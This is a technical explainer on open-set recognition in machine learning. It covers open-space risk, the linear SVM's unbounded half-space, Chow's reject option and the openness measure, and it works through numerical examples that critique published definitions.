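# Open-space risk and compact abating probability in classical open-set recognition

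## Why ordinary classifiers label inputs far from their training data

In open-set recognition, a classifier, which is a function fitted to labelled examples, must identify inputs from the classes in its training data and reject inputs from all other classes. Most work on classification assumes a closed set, in which every input that arrives after training belongs to one of these known classes. In an open set, some inputs come from unknown classes, which had no examples in training.

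In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues gave what they believed was the first formal definition of the problem. Their running example is a classifier for dogs, trained on images of dogs and on images of frogs and birds as known examples of other animals. A computer first converts each image into a vector of numbers (one method in the paper produces 3,780 per image), and the space of all such vectors is called the feature space. Training places a boundary in this space between the dogs and the other animals. At test time, the classifier labels both an owl and a raccoon "dog" because both fall on the dogs' side of the boundary. The owl is just across it, while the raccoon is well beyond the dogs, in a region with no training examples.

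The owl is a near miss that a slightly better boundary could fix. The raccoon is harder to fix because no training example lies beyond the dogs to limit how far their label extends. *Managing the unknown*, a survey of the field by Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2023), explains that closed-set classifiers in general divide the whole feature space among the known classes, so they assign any unknown input to one of those classes, often with high confidence.

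Adding "unknown" as one more class does not fix this, because the training data contain no information about how the unknown class is distributed, as Dalitz (2009) explains in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*. Collecting more negatives, meaning examples from outside the class of interest, helps where a good sample is possible. Systems that search images for one kind of object often train on millions of negatives. But negatives constrain the boundary only in the regions where they lie, so training on frogs and birds may not constrain it near raccoons.

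### Measuring success when most inputs are negatives

An open-set test usually has few inputs from the class of interest and far more from elsewhere, so accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide. Scheirer and colleagues imagine a classifier that finds 1 of 100 positive test samples and wrongly accepts none of 100,000 negatives. Its accuracy is 99.9% (100,001 correct decisions out of 100,100), but it misses nearly all the inputs it was meant to find.

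They therefore turn to two other quantities. Precision is the fraction of accepted inputs that really belong to the class, and recall is the fraction of the class's inputs that the classifier accepts. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of the two:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The classifier just described has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.01, so its F is appropriately low, at about 0.02. F would also be low, at about 0.002, for a classifier that accepted everything in the same test, because its recall would be 1 but its precision would be about 0.001.

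An F-measure is hard to interpret or compare across experiments without knowing the test's mix of positives and negatives, because precision depends on the number of negatives. A classifier that accepts 75 of 100 positives and wrongly accepts 1% of negatives has an F-measure of about 0.81 when the test contains 1,000 negatives, but about 0.13 when it contains 100,000.

### The linear support vector machine and its half-space

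The classifier in the dog example is a support vector machine, or SVM, the method on which most of the early open-set work builds. In its linear form it computes a score

f(x) = w·x + b,

where x is the input's feature vector, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant called the bias term. A positive score means "dog" and a negative score means "not dog". The points with score zero form a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and w points at a right angle to it.

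Many boundaries may separate the training examples. Writing yᵢ = +1 for a dog and yᵢ = −1 for anything else, the SVM picks the one that solves

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

The constraint puts each example on its correct side with a score of at least 1 in absolute value. Since the distance from a point to the boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖, minimising ‖w‖ places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. This distance is the margin. (Practical versions allow some violations of the constraint but penalise them.) A wide margin is sensible between dogs and frogs, but the optimisation has no term for the space on the far side of the dogs, so how f labels inputs there is a by-product of its formula.

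That by-product is easy to work out. Start at any point x and move a distance t in the direction of a unit vector u. The score becomes

f(x + tu) = f(x) + t(w·u).

If w·u is positive, the score rises without limit, in proportion to the distance travelled along u. This is true of half of all directions. The positive region, the points the classifier accepts, is therefore a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, out to infinity. Scheirer and colleagues point out that almost all of it is open space, meaning feature space far from every training example.

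An example with one feature shows how misplaced this confidence can be. Suppose the known non-dogs have values of 1 or less and the dogs have values between 3 and 5. The boundary with the widest margin is at 2, with w = 1 and b = −2, so the dogs score between 1 and 3. An unknown animal with a value of 1,000 scores 998. If a larger score means more confidence, the classifier is more confident that this animal is a dog than it is about any of the known dogs. The S-shaped curve usually used to convert scores into probabilities between 0 and 1 would give it a probability indistinguishable from 1.

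### Kernels, training on one class, and several classes at once

Linear scores are only one option. A kernel SVM replaces the dot product with a kernel K(x, x′), a function that measures how similar two points are, and its score is a weighted sum over training examples:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b.

Training sets the weights αᵢ, which are never negative. Most are typically zero, and the examples with nonzero weights are the support vectors that give the method its name. The kernel K(x, x′) is the dot product Φ(x)·Φ(x′), where Φ maps the points into another space. The boundary is flat in that space but can curve in the original one. Choosing K(x, x′) = x·x′ gives the linear SVM, with w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ.

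The most common alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), where γ > 0 sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With this kernel, every term of the sum shrinks to zero as x moves away from the training data. The score therefore approaches the bias term b instead of growing, and the sign of b decides the label of every remote point. The unbounded confidence in the last example is thus a property of linear scores and does not occur in every SVM.

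Another thought is that the negatives are the source of the trouble, since they define "dog" by contrast with frogs and birds. The one-class SVM, which Schölkopf and colleagues introduced, dispenses with them. It trains on dogs alone and treats the origin of the space as the only member of a second class. With m training examples it solves

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/νm) Σᵢ ξᵢ − ρ subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

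Here ρ is the score a point must reach to be accepted, ξᵢ measures how far example i falls short of it, and ν, a number between 0 and 1, sets how heavily shortfalls count. The solution separates most of the dogs from the origin by as wide a gap as possible. But with a linear kernel, the accepted region is again a half-space. The plane touches the near edge of the dogs, and everything on the side away from the origin is labeled a dog, so the raccoon is still labeled a dog even when the frogs and birds are left out of training.

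One-class SVMs more often use RBF kernels. The literature that Scheirer and colleagues review reports that these classifiers tend instead to fit the training examples too tightly and reject new members of the class, and that their results depend heavily on the kernel and its parameters, which researchers often chose ad hoc.

Tasks with several known classes usually reduce to the two-class case. In the one-vs-rest scheme (also called 1-vs-all), each known class gets its own SVM, trained with that class as positive and all the other known classes as negative. A new input takes the label whose SVM gives the highest score, so it is always assigned to some known class. Rejecting inputs whose scores are all negative excludes part of the feature space, but with linear SVMs the accepted part is still a union of half-spaces, one per class.

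Scheirer and colleagues add that these boundaries are unstable far from the training data, where nobody has checked them. One additional training example can tilt a boundary slightly as the margin readjusts. The tilt hardly matters near the data, but its effect grows with distance. A one-degree tilt moves the boundary by about 17 units at a distance of 1,000 units, so a single new example may change the label of a remote point.

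### Thresholds and Chow's reject option

Face recognition researchers encountered the open-set problem early, because a security system must handle people who are not in its database. Phillips and colleagues described a framework for evaluating such systems in which a match counts only if its score reaches an operating threshold τ. Li and Wechsler likewise noted that the system needs a way to reject faces that have no counterpart in the database. According to Scheirer and colleagues, this work defined how to test open-set systems but did not formally define the recognition problem itself.

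How well a threshold works depends on the score it is applied to. Requiring w·x + b ≥ τ moves the flat boundary of a linear SVM towards the dogs, or past them, but the accepted region is still a half-space. In the toy case, a threshold of 4 would reject every dog and still accept the animal at 1,000.

The theory of rejection is older still. It goes back to Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, and to his later paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a wrong label costs 1 and a refusal costs t. Naming the most probable class costs, on average, the probability that this class is wrong. It is therefore cheaper to refuse whenever

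P(ωᵢ | x) < 1 − t for every class ωᵢ,

where P(ωᵢ | x) is the probability of class ωᵢ given the input x. With t = 0.2, the classifier answers only if some class has a probability of at least 0.8. Chow showed that no other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer refusals. As Dalitz stresses, though, he assumed that all the classes and their probabilities are known in advance. Under that assumption the only reason to refuse is ambiguity, as when a character could be either of two letters.

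The raccoon is not ambiguous in this sense. With two classes and a linear score, Chow's rule refuses to label inputs in a strip of fixed width along the boundary, and the strip's share of a region around the data shrinks toward zero as the region grows. The same happens with several classes when each has a linear score f_y(x) = w_y·x + b_y and softmax turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(f_y(x)). Along a straight path away from the data, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit in all but a few exceptional directions, so the top probability tends to 1 and a refusal becomes less likely.

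Could the fault lie in these crude probability estimates? Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, show that perfect ones would not rescue the rule. Let L be a class that is missing from training. A classifier that has learned the known classes perfectly reports, for each known class y,

P_train(y | x) = P_test(y | x) / (1 − P_test(L | x)).

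Dividing the known probabilities so that they sum to 1 removes the share that belongs to the unknown class. Suppose an input has a 90% chance of being a raccoon, which is the unknown class, a 9% chance of being a dog and a 1% chance of being a frog. After the division, the dog has 90% and the frog 10%, so Chow's rule with t = 0.2 accepts the input as a dog. The best possible rule refuses an input whenever the probability of the unknown class, P_test(L | x), exceeds a level set by the costs. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that for any threshold on the top known-class probability, there are class probabilities for which the two rules disagree.

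This is a worst-case result, and thresholding still has some value in practice. The same paper calls the top softmax probability a remarkably effective baseline for detecting inputs from outside the training distribution. Thresholding can reject some unknown inputs because they fall between the known classes, where the probabilities are split. Dalitz regards these rejections as a side effect, which seems right for the classifiers considered here, because the rule does not use distance from the data to decide what to reject.

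*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection, which means rejecting inputs too unlike the training examples. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. Ambiguous inputs commonly lie near the decision boundary, while novel ones lie where training data are scarce or absent. Dubuisson and Masson proposed a novelty rejection rule called "distance reject" in 1993. It rejects an input if the average distance to its k nearest training examples is too large. Scheirer and colleagues kept the SVM but added a separate penalty to its training objective for accepting regions far from the training data.

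## Open-space risk: the definition and its versions

To define this penalty, which they call open-space risk, Scheirer and colleagues begin with the quantity a classifier would ideally minimise, which is its average loss over every input it might receive:

R_I(f) = ∫ L(x, y, f(x)) dP(x, y).

Here y is the true class of input x and f(x) is the classifier's answer. The loss L is zero for a correct answer and at least zero for a wrong one. P is the joint distribution of inputs and classes, meaning how often each combination occurs. For the dog classifier, P would include how often raccoons appear and where their vectors lie. Nobody has this information, so the ideal risk R_I can't be computed.

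The usual substitute is the empirical risk, the error on the training examples. Many functions fit a finite set of examples equally well, so researchers typically also require the function to be smooth. This still does not help with the raccoon, since two classifiers can have the same empirical risk even if one accepts the raccoon and the other rejects it.

### From indifference to volume

Scheirer and colleagues argue that we also know where the positive training examples are and that, far from them, there is no good basis for giving a point the label of interest. They considered defining open space as every point where "dog" is not the most probable class, but finding those points is the recognition problem itself. Distance from the training data is a cruder criterion, but it requires no knowledge of P.

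To turn this into a penalty, they appeal to the principle of indifference, an old rule in probability theory. It assigns equal probabilities to a set of alternatives when there is no known reason to favour any of them. Applied to open space, it makes every label, known or unknown, equally likely at every point. (Strictly, this cannot hold for the infinitely many classes that the paper allows, since no distribution gives them all the same probability. The argument only needs the chance of an error to be about the same throughout open space.)

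The penalty also depends on how often inputs land in each part of open space. With no reason to favor one part over another, the paper assumes that probability is proportional to volume within a bounded region. The region has to be bounded because a constant density over an infinite space would total either zero or infinity, not one. Volume here means Lebesgue measure, which extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. Under these assumptions, a classifier that accepts twice as much open space would make, on average, twice as many errors there.

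The 2013 definition uses a large ball S_o that contains all the positive training examples and all the open space O that the classifier accepts. With f(x) = 1 where the classifier accepts and f(x) = 0 where it does not, the open-space risk is

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_{S_o} f(x) dx.

The integral in the numerator is the accepted volume far from the data, and the one in the denominator is the total accepted volume. R_O therefore lies between 0 and 1.

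The definition divides by the accepted volume, so the risk is the chance that a point drawn at random from the accepted region is far from the data. This is a little surprising, because the indifference argument leads most naturally to dividing by the volume of the whole ball, which would give the share of all inputs that land in accepted open space. Under the actual definition, a classifier can lower its risk by rejecting distant points, but also by accepting more nearby ones. If it accepts 10 units of volume near the data and 10 far away, its risk is 0.5. If it then increases the nearby volume to 30 units and still accepts the same 10 far away, its risk falls to 0.25.

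### Balancing open space against training errors

A classifier with a low open-space risk may still be useless, for example because it rejects most dogs. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as finding the function f that minimises

R_O(f) + λ R_E(f),

where R_E is the empirical risk on the positive examples and the known negatives. The search runs over some set H of permitted functions, such as all linear classifiers. The constant λ multiplies the training error, so a larger λ gives the training data more influence and open space less. The unknown classes do not appear in the formula, and the first term stands in for them. For R_E the paper allows many measures of error but considers the inverse of the F-measure the most appropriate.

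Some applications need a firm limit on one kind of error. A face verification system, for instance, may have a maximum rate at which it can accept impostors. For this purpose the paper adds optional constraints on the training errors. With m positive examples vᵢ and n known negatives kⱼ, they are

Σᵢ φ(f(vᵢ)) ≤ αm and Σⱼ φ(−f(kⱼ)) ≤ βn.

Here f is a score that is positive for accepted points, and φ is a loss such as the hinge loss φ(z) = max(0, 1 − z). (The paper omits the minus sign in the second constraint, but without it the hinge loss would penalise correct rejections.) A rejected dog has a score of zero or less, so its loss is at least 1. The first constraint therefore allows at most αm rejected dogs, which is 10 for 200 dogs and α = 0.05. A classifier that satisfies both constraints may not exist, so the paper suggests fixing one of the two limits and choosing R_E so that the optimisation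 improves the other error rate.

### Three versions of the ratio

The 2013 definition does not specify the distance at which "far from the data" begins. It also requires a ball that contains all the accepted open space. A linear SVM accepts a half-space, which no ball can contain, so the formula, read literally, does not apply to the classifier that motivated it.

Later versions are more explicit. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, write open space as

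O = S_o − ∪ᵢ B_r(xᵢ),

where B_r(xᵢ) is the ball of radius r around training example xᵢ. Everything in the large ball that is more than r from every example is open space, whether or not the classifier accepts it. Zhang, Liu and Suen (2020), in *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition*, credit this version to a 2014 paper by Scheirer, Jain and Boult, *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*. The risk is still the 2013 ratio, and Rudd, Scheirer and colleagues (2015) also use it with a large ball S_o. Since S_o now has a fixed radius r_o, the ratio is defined for a half-space too, because only the part inside the ball counts.

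*Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) describes open space as everything outside the support of the training samples, which roughly means the region they occupy. But a finite set of points has no volume, so if only the points themselves counted as near, nearly every accepted region would have a risk of 1. The definition therefore needs to include some space around each point, such as a ball of radius r, so that new dogs can fall outside open space.

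The same paper extends the ratio to several known classes. The numerator is the volume of the union of the open space accepted for each class, and the denominator is the volume of all the space that receives any known label. A point labelled "dog" among the frog training examples does not count as open space under this definition, because training examples are nearby, so the mistake counts towards the empirical risk instead.

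The third version comes from Boult and colleagues' 2019 paper *Learning and the Unknown*. They divide the accepted volume in open space by only the accepted volume near the data, so the ratio can exceed 1. A classifier that accepts an infinite volume of open space has infinite risk. Boult and colleagues use this as the formal test for an open-set algorithm, which must keep its open-space risk finite.

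An example in the plane shows how the versions differ. Suppose the training data fill a disc of radius 1 and the classifier accepts a disc of radius 2 with the same centre. The accepted area is 4π, of which 3π lies outside the data's disc. If everything outside the data's disc is open space, the 2013 ratio is 3π/4π = 0.75 and the 2019 ratio is 3π/π = 3. In the 2014 version with r = 0.5, the small balls cover a disc of radius 1.5, which has an area of 2.25π. This leaves 1.75π of the accepted area as open space, so the risk is 1.75π/4π, or about 0.44.

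| Version | Open space | Accepted open volume is divided by | Accepted disc of radius 2 | Half-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Space far from the data, inside a large ball | All accepted volume in the ball | 0.75 | Close to 1 if the ball is cut off at a large radius |
| 2014 | Points of the large ball more than r from every training example | All accepted volume in the ball | 0.44 for r = 0.5 | Close to 1 if the ball is large |
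| 2019 | Space far from the data, with no outer limit | Accepted volume near the data | 3 | Infinite |

When the accepted region fits inside the large ball and "near" has the same meaning throughout, the 2013 ratio equals q/(1 + q), where q is the 2019 ratio. The two ratios therefore rank such classifiers in the same order, but the gaps between classifiers differ in size. If the classifier in the example accepted a disc of radius 10, the 2013 ratio would be 0.99 and the 2019 ratio 99. With a radius of 100, the 2013 ratio would rise by only about 0.01, to 0.9999, while the 2019 ratio would rise to 9,999.

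The range of f also varies. In the 2013 ratio f is 0 or 1, but Bendale and Boult let it be a real-valued score that is positive for accepted points and zero or negative for rejected ones. Negative scores would cancel positive ones in the integrals, so the ratio makes sense only if the scores are never negative, in which case it weights accepted volume by confidence. In the example above, a score of 1 inside the data's disc and 0.1 in the ring around it would reduce the risk from 0.75 to 0.3π/(1.3π), or about 0.23, without changing the accepted region.

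### The risk of a half-space

To apply their ratio to a linear SVM, Scheirer and colleagues use a simplified picture that they call the shell model. The ball S_y has radius r_y and contains the training data. The much larger ball S_o has radius r_o and the same centre. Everything between the two is open space and forms a shell S. The SVM accepts a half-space h, and the positive examples all lie in the half of the small ball that h covers. The risk is then

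R_Sh = vol(S ∩ h) / vol(S_o ∩ h) = 1 − vol(S_y ∩ h) / vol(S_o ∩ h).

The second step uses the fact that the shell is the large ball minus the small one. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball is a constant times its radius to the power d. If the boundary of h passes through the common centre, it cuts both balls exactly in half, and the constants and the factor of one half cancel:

R_Sh = 1 − (r_y / r_o)^d.

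The result is approximate if the boundary does not pass through the centre. If the outer radius is 10 times the inner one, the risk is 1 − 1/100 = 0.99 in the plane and 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ in 10 dimensions. For any fixed d, the risk approaches 1 as r_o grows, which makes precise the earlier remark that a half-space is almost entirely open space.

Because the factor of one half cancels, a classifier that accepts the whole large ball has the same shell-model risk as the half-space, 1 − (r_y / r_o)^d. In the plane, so does one that accepts only a one-degree wedge with its tip at the centre, since the wedge contains the same fraction of the disc and of the shell. The ratio depends on how the accepted region divides between near and far, so rejecting half of the ball does not by itself lower it. The wedge would have a high empirical risk because it would miss most of the dogs, but the half-space and the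 accept-everything classifier differ in empirical risk only through how they treat the known negatives. Scheirer and colleagues propose a slab between two parallel planes as a remedy. For the slab, they measure the accepted volume as a share of the whole large ball instead, and this share does tend to zero.

High dimensions cause a further difficulty. With 3,780 features, as in the image vectors mentioned earlier, nearly all the volume of a ball lies just under its surface. If r_o is only 1% larger than r_y, the risk of a half-space differs from 1 by less than 10⁻¹⁶. The same is true of a classifier that accepts only the larger ball, which most people would consider a tight fit. The 2013 ratio therefore barely distinguishes a close-fitting region from an infinite one. The 2019 ratio does distinguish them, since it is infinite for the half-space and about 2 × 10¹⁶ for the ball, but a number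 that large is hard to use for anything except checking that it is finite.

### The choice of r and λ

None of the three versions gives a rule for deciding where open space begins. In the example of the two discs, the 2014 risk is about 0.61 for r = 0.25, 0.44 for r = 0.5 and 0 for r = 1, with the same classifier and data. If r is smaller than the gaps between neighbouring training examples, some of the space between them counts as open. If r is large enough, the raccoon's position counts as near the dogs, and accepting it adds nothing to the risk. The outer radius r_o matters less for a bounded classifier, because once S_o contains everything the classifier accepts, enlarging S_o does not change the 2013 ratio.

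The constant λ is equally free, and its effect depends on the version of the risk used. Suppose one classifier misses 5% of the dogs and has a 2013 risk of 0.2, while another misses none and has a risk of 0.4. If R_E is the share of dogs missed, the totals are 0.2 + 0.05λ and 0.4, so the second classifier is better when λ is greater than 4. Their 2019 risks are 0.25 and about 0.67, so under that version the second is better only when λ is greater than about 8.3. The two versions rank regions in the same order, but using the same λ with each can still lead to different choices of classifier.

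The training examples alone cannot settle these choices. Scheirer and colleagues suggest holding out some classes from training and treating them as unknown in tests. A researcher could tune r and λ the same way, but the values would then suit the held-out classes, and other unknown classes, such as raccoons, may lie elsewhere.

For a classifier that accepts nothing, the ratio is 0/0 in all three versions, because it accepts no volume in open space or near the data. The natural fix is to set its open-space risk to zero, which leaves only the empirical term to rule it out. If R_E is the inverse of the F-measure, the classifier is ruled out for any positive λ, because its F-measure is zero by convention and the inverse is infinite. If R_E is the share of dogs missed, its total is λ, because it misses every dog. The classifier that accepts the disc of radius 2 misses no dogs and has a total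 of 0.75, so accepting nothing would be the better solution whenever λ is below 0.75.

### Zero, finite and minimal risk

Researchers say that algorithms "manage" or "limit" open-space risk, but these words can mean different things. The strictest meaning is zero risk. In the 2014 version, this requires the classifier to reject practically everything more than r from the training examples. A classifier can always do this by accepting only a tiny ball around each training dog, which also excludes every known negative. Its open-space risk is zero and it makes no training errors, so it minimises R_O + λR_E for every value of λ. But it is useless, because a new dog will rarely fall inside one of the balls.

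The minimisation problem has a bad solution whenever H contains functions this flexible. Any ability to recognise new dogs must come from restrictions on H, such as requiring a flat boundary. Bendale and Boult prove that certain scores always have a threshold at which the open-space risk is zero, but warn that at this threshold "there may be minimal or no generalization ability".

Finite risk, the 2019 criterion, is much weaker. It excludes the half-space but allows a disc with a radius of one million. If the data fill a disc of radius 1, the larger disc has a 2019 ratio of 10¹² − 1, which is finite. The criterion also excludes nothing when the feature space itself has a finite volume. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) makes this point, noting that earlier work required bounded open-space risk and that this requirement is important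 for classifiers in unbounded spaces.

Finite risk also does not mean that the accepted region is bounded. Suppose a classifier accepts the data's disc of radius 1 and a spike along the horizontal axis, made up of every point with x₁ > 0 and |x₂| < exp(−x₁). The spike never ends, but it narrows so quickly that its total area is 2. The 2019 ratio is therefore below 2/π, or about 0.64, well below the 3 for the disc of radius 2. Yet this classifier accepts the point (1000, 0) and every point farther out on the axis, while the disc of radius 2 accepts nothing at a distance greater than 2. Ruling out acceptance at arbitrary distances requires bounding the region directly, which also guarantees that its volume is finite.

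The minimal risk depends on H and may be large or even infinite. If H contains only half-spaces, even the best of them has a 2013 ratio close to 1 in a large ball and an infinite 2019 ratio. An algorithm can therefore solve the minimisation problem exactly and still fail the 2019 criterion.

### Other definitions

Scheirer and colleagues call their ratio "only one theoretical possibility" and expect that other definitions could capture the idea more precisely. Their formula has no loss function, so accepting a raccoon as a dog counts as the same error whether the classifier sorts holiday photographs or controls a door. It also contains no class priors (how common each class is) and no class-conditional densities (where the members of each class tend to lie). They note that a definition could include all of these but would need further assumptions, because the priors and distributions of the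 unknown classes are unknown.

*Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning* (2021) defines risk probabilistically. It groups all unknown classes into one class and weights each error by its probability under a distribution that covers both known and unknown inputs. The learner still sees only examples of known classes. The paper proves that learning is possible in a weakened sense, but only under additional assumptions, which Scheirer and colleagues had anticipated this approach would need.

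The volume ratio avoids such assumptions about the unknown classes by treating all of open space alike. In *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) call the ratio a qualitative description of the risk, because the unknown classes are not available for quantitative analysis. They consider the 2013 problem statement rather theoretical but say it guided later algorithms. Zhang and colleagues say the practical difficulty is deciding what counts as open space and finding a computationally tractable risk term.

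Few algorithms compute the ratio. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) says that open space is in theory infinite and that bounding it directly is nearly impossible. It instead trains a network to keep examples of known classes at least a set distance from a sample of other inputs. Scheirer and colleagues had already warned that computing R_O for a given classifier may be intractable. For linear classifiers, they replaced it with a simpler penalty based on distances between planes.

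## Openness: how many test classes were missing from training

Open-space risk describes a classifier. Scheirer and colleagues also wanted a number for the recognition problem itself, since a dog classifier that meets one unknown kind of animal has a different task from one that meets fifty. They call this number openness and compute it from three counts of classes:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)).

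The training classes have examples in the training data. The testing classes are all the classes in the test, known or unknown, and the target classes are the ones the system must identify. If the three counts are equal, the fraction is 1 and the openness is 0, so the problem is closed. If the number of testing classes grows while the other two counts stay fixed, the openness rises towards 1, or 100%.

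The square root slows this rise. With 12 training classes, 12 targets and 94 testing classes, the openness is 52%, but without the root it would be 77%. With 1,000 testing classes, the two values are 85% and 98%. The root does not change which of two problems is more open. Scheirer and colleagues considered the version without the root less meaningful because moderate numbers of classes already bring it close to 1. They also deliberately left out the number of training examples per class because, although it affects a classifier's accuracy, they do not regard it as a property of the problem.

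Their definition of open-set recognition requires openness above zero, but openness does not appear in the quantity to be minimised, R_O + λR_E. It is mainly a label for tests, and they recommend testing at several levels of openness.

### What counts as a target class

Two experiments in the 2013 paper show how much depends on the target count. One is a face verification test with 12 known people, in which up to 82 other people act as impostors. The 12 known people are both the training classes and the targets, so with all 94 people in the test the openness is

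1 − √(24/106) ≈ 0.52.

With only 30 people in the test it is 1 − √(24/42) ≈ 0.24. Both results match the paper's figures of 52% and 24%.

The other experiment uses 88 classes of objects. Each classifier learns to detect one class, trains on that class and a few others as negatives, and then faces all 88. The paper gives an openness of 42% with 30 negative classes in training and 82% with 3. Since each classifier has one class to identify, one target seems the natural count, but this gives 1 − √(60/89) ≈ 0.18 and 1 − √(6/89) ≈ 0.74. The published values appear only if all 88 classes count as targets:

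1 − √(60/176) ≈ 0.42 and 1 − √(6/176) ≈ 0.82.

They also require leaving the positive class out of the training count, although the classifier trained on it. Including it gives 41% and 79%.

In *Multi-class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion* (2014), Jain, Scheirer and Boult repeated the object test and wrote the formula in a way that explains the 88. Their denominator is m × η + e, where m is the number of separate classifiers in the experiment, η is the number of targets for each and e is the number of classes in the test. The experiment has 88 detectors with one target each, so m × η is 88. (They do count the positive class as a training class.) Oddly, this makes openness depend on how many detectors the researcher trains. With 30 training classes, openness is 42% for the full set of detectors and 18% for a dog detector alone, even though the dog detector faces the same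 88 classes in both cases.

### The revised formula

In their survey, Geng and colleagues object that the 2013 paper never states how the target, training and testing classes are related. Most later work assumes that the target and training classes are the same and that all of them appear in the test. But a system may need to identify only some of the classes it trained on. With 3 target, 10 training and 15 testing classes, the formula gives an openness of 1 − √(20/18), or about −0.05, even though the test contains five unknown classes.

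Geng and colleagues argue that openness should depend only on the training and testing classes, and they drop the targets:

revised openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (training classes + testing classes)).

Under the revised formula, the counter-example has an openness of about 0.11. The revised formula is the 2013 formula with the training classes as targets, so openness values don't change for work that already followed this convention. The values for the face test stay the same, while those for the object test drop to 29% and 74%.

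| Test | Published openness | One target | Training classes as targets (revised formula) | All testing classes as targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces: 12 training, 30 testing classes | 24% | 12% | 24% | 37% |
| Faces: 12 training, 94 testing classes | 52% | 50% | 52% | 64% |
| Objects: 30 training, 88 testing classes | 42% | 18% | 29% | 42% |
| Objects: 3 training, 88 testing classes | 82% | 74% | 74% | 82% |

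The two experiments in the 2013 paper thus follow different conventions, so their percentages are not comparable. The face test, at 52%, looks only 10 points more open than the object test, at 42%, but the gap is more than 20 points in either of the last two columns.

A drawback of the revised formula is that it ignores the number of target classes. Scheirer and colleagues included that number because they thought a problem with one class of interest was intuitively less open than a problem with many. Under the revised formula, finding dogs among 88 classes is as open as naming every training class among the same 88. Geng and colleagues describe their formula as only relatively more reasonable and leave room for more precise ones.

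If every training class appears in the test, the revised openness is 1 − √(2p/(1 + p)), where p is the share of test classes that are known. Openness is about 18% when half the test classes are unknown and reaches 50% only when six out of seven are unknown, so it is not the percentage of test classes that are new.

Other papers define openness differently. *Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe* (2015) defines it as the share of classes unseen in training, which is 87% for the face test with 94 people. *Open-Set Recognition Using Intra-Class Splitting* (2019) uses 1 − √p, which gives 64% for that test. If every training class appears in the test, these measures and the revised formula rank tests in the same order, because each falls as p rises. But an openness value means little unless the paper states its formula and class counts.

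### What the class counts leave out

Papers often treat openness as a measure of how hard a test is, although it depends only on the numbers of classes. *Open-set Recognition via Augmentation-based Similarity Learning* (2022) calls it the difficulty level of a task, and *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* (2022) calls it a measure of complexity. Two benchmarks in the first paper have the same openness, 13.39%, because each has six known classes and four unknown ones. One consists of small photographs of animals and vehicles and the other of house numbers, and their equal openness is no reason to expect them to be equally hard.

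Openness does not measure how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones, an obvious omission that *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) acknowledges. Suppose a classifier knows dogs, frogs and birds, and the test adds one unknown class. The openness is 7% whether that class is wolves or lorries, though wolves are surely harder to tell from dogs than lorries are.

Openness also depends on how finely the classes are divided. The CIFAR+50 benchmark has four known non-animal classes and 50 unknown animal classes, so its openness is 63%. If the animal images all carried the single label "animal", there would be one unknown class and the openness would be 6%, even though the classifier's input would be the same.

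The formula also doesn't account for how often each class occurs. An unknown class adds one to the count whether it supplies one test image or a thousand. In the face test, each person contributes 14 test images, so adding people also adds negatives. If each verifier scores every image, it scores 14 images of its own person and 154 of others in the closed version, but 14 and 1,302 in the version with 94 people. For a classifier that accepts 75% of positives and 1% of negatives, as in the earlier example, the added negatives alone would lower the F-measure from about 0.81 to 0.56. Part of any decline with openness in this test may therefore come from the changing mix of images. The object test avoids this problem by keeping 30 positive and 435 negative test images throughout and varying only the number of classes in training.

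Differences in the error measure may also explain why later results disagree. *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* used 15 known classes and between 15 and 85 unknown ones, and found that the accuracy of a plain linear classification layer dropped rapidly as openness grew. *Open-Set Recognition Using Intra-Class Splitting* used 6 known classes and between 20 and 200 unknown ones, and found that all three of its methods stayed stable. The second paper measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on known and unknown inputs, so adding more unknown images to the test does not by itself change the score. The methods and datasets also differ, so the error measure is only a likely part of the explanation.

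Finally, openness does not depend on the features. Scheirer and colleagues ran the face test with two ways of converting photographs into vectors, and the openness was the same for both. But a classifier that limits its open-space risk can reject raccoons only if the features place them far from the dogs rather than among them.

Openness does not bound any error rate. At 52% openness, the error rate on inputs from unknown classes can range from 0%, for a classifier that rejects every input, to 100%, for one that accepts every input. To measure a particular classifier's performance, a researcher has to test it with classes held out of training. Jain and colleagues repeat this test with different random choices of classes and call the procedure cross-class validation. The experimenter sets the openness by choosing the class counts.

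### Setting a rejection threshold from openness

Some authors have also used openness inside the classifier. W-SVM and PI-SVM, two methods from 2014, turn SVM scores into probabilities and reject an input if its best probability is below a threshold. For both methods, their authors set this threshold by the rule

threshold = 0.5 × openness.

In one of Jain and colleagues' tests, PI-SVM is trained on six handwritten digits and tested on all ten. The openness is 13%, so the threshold is about 0.07. If the test also included the 26 letters, the openness would rise to 47% and the threshold to 0.23. The classifier would then accept an input with a probability of 0.15 as a digit in the first test but reject it in the second, even though the input and the training data were the same.

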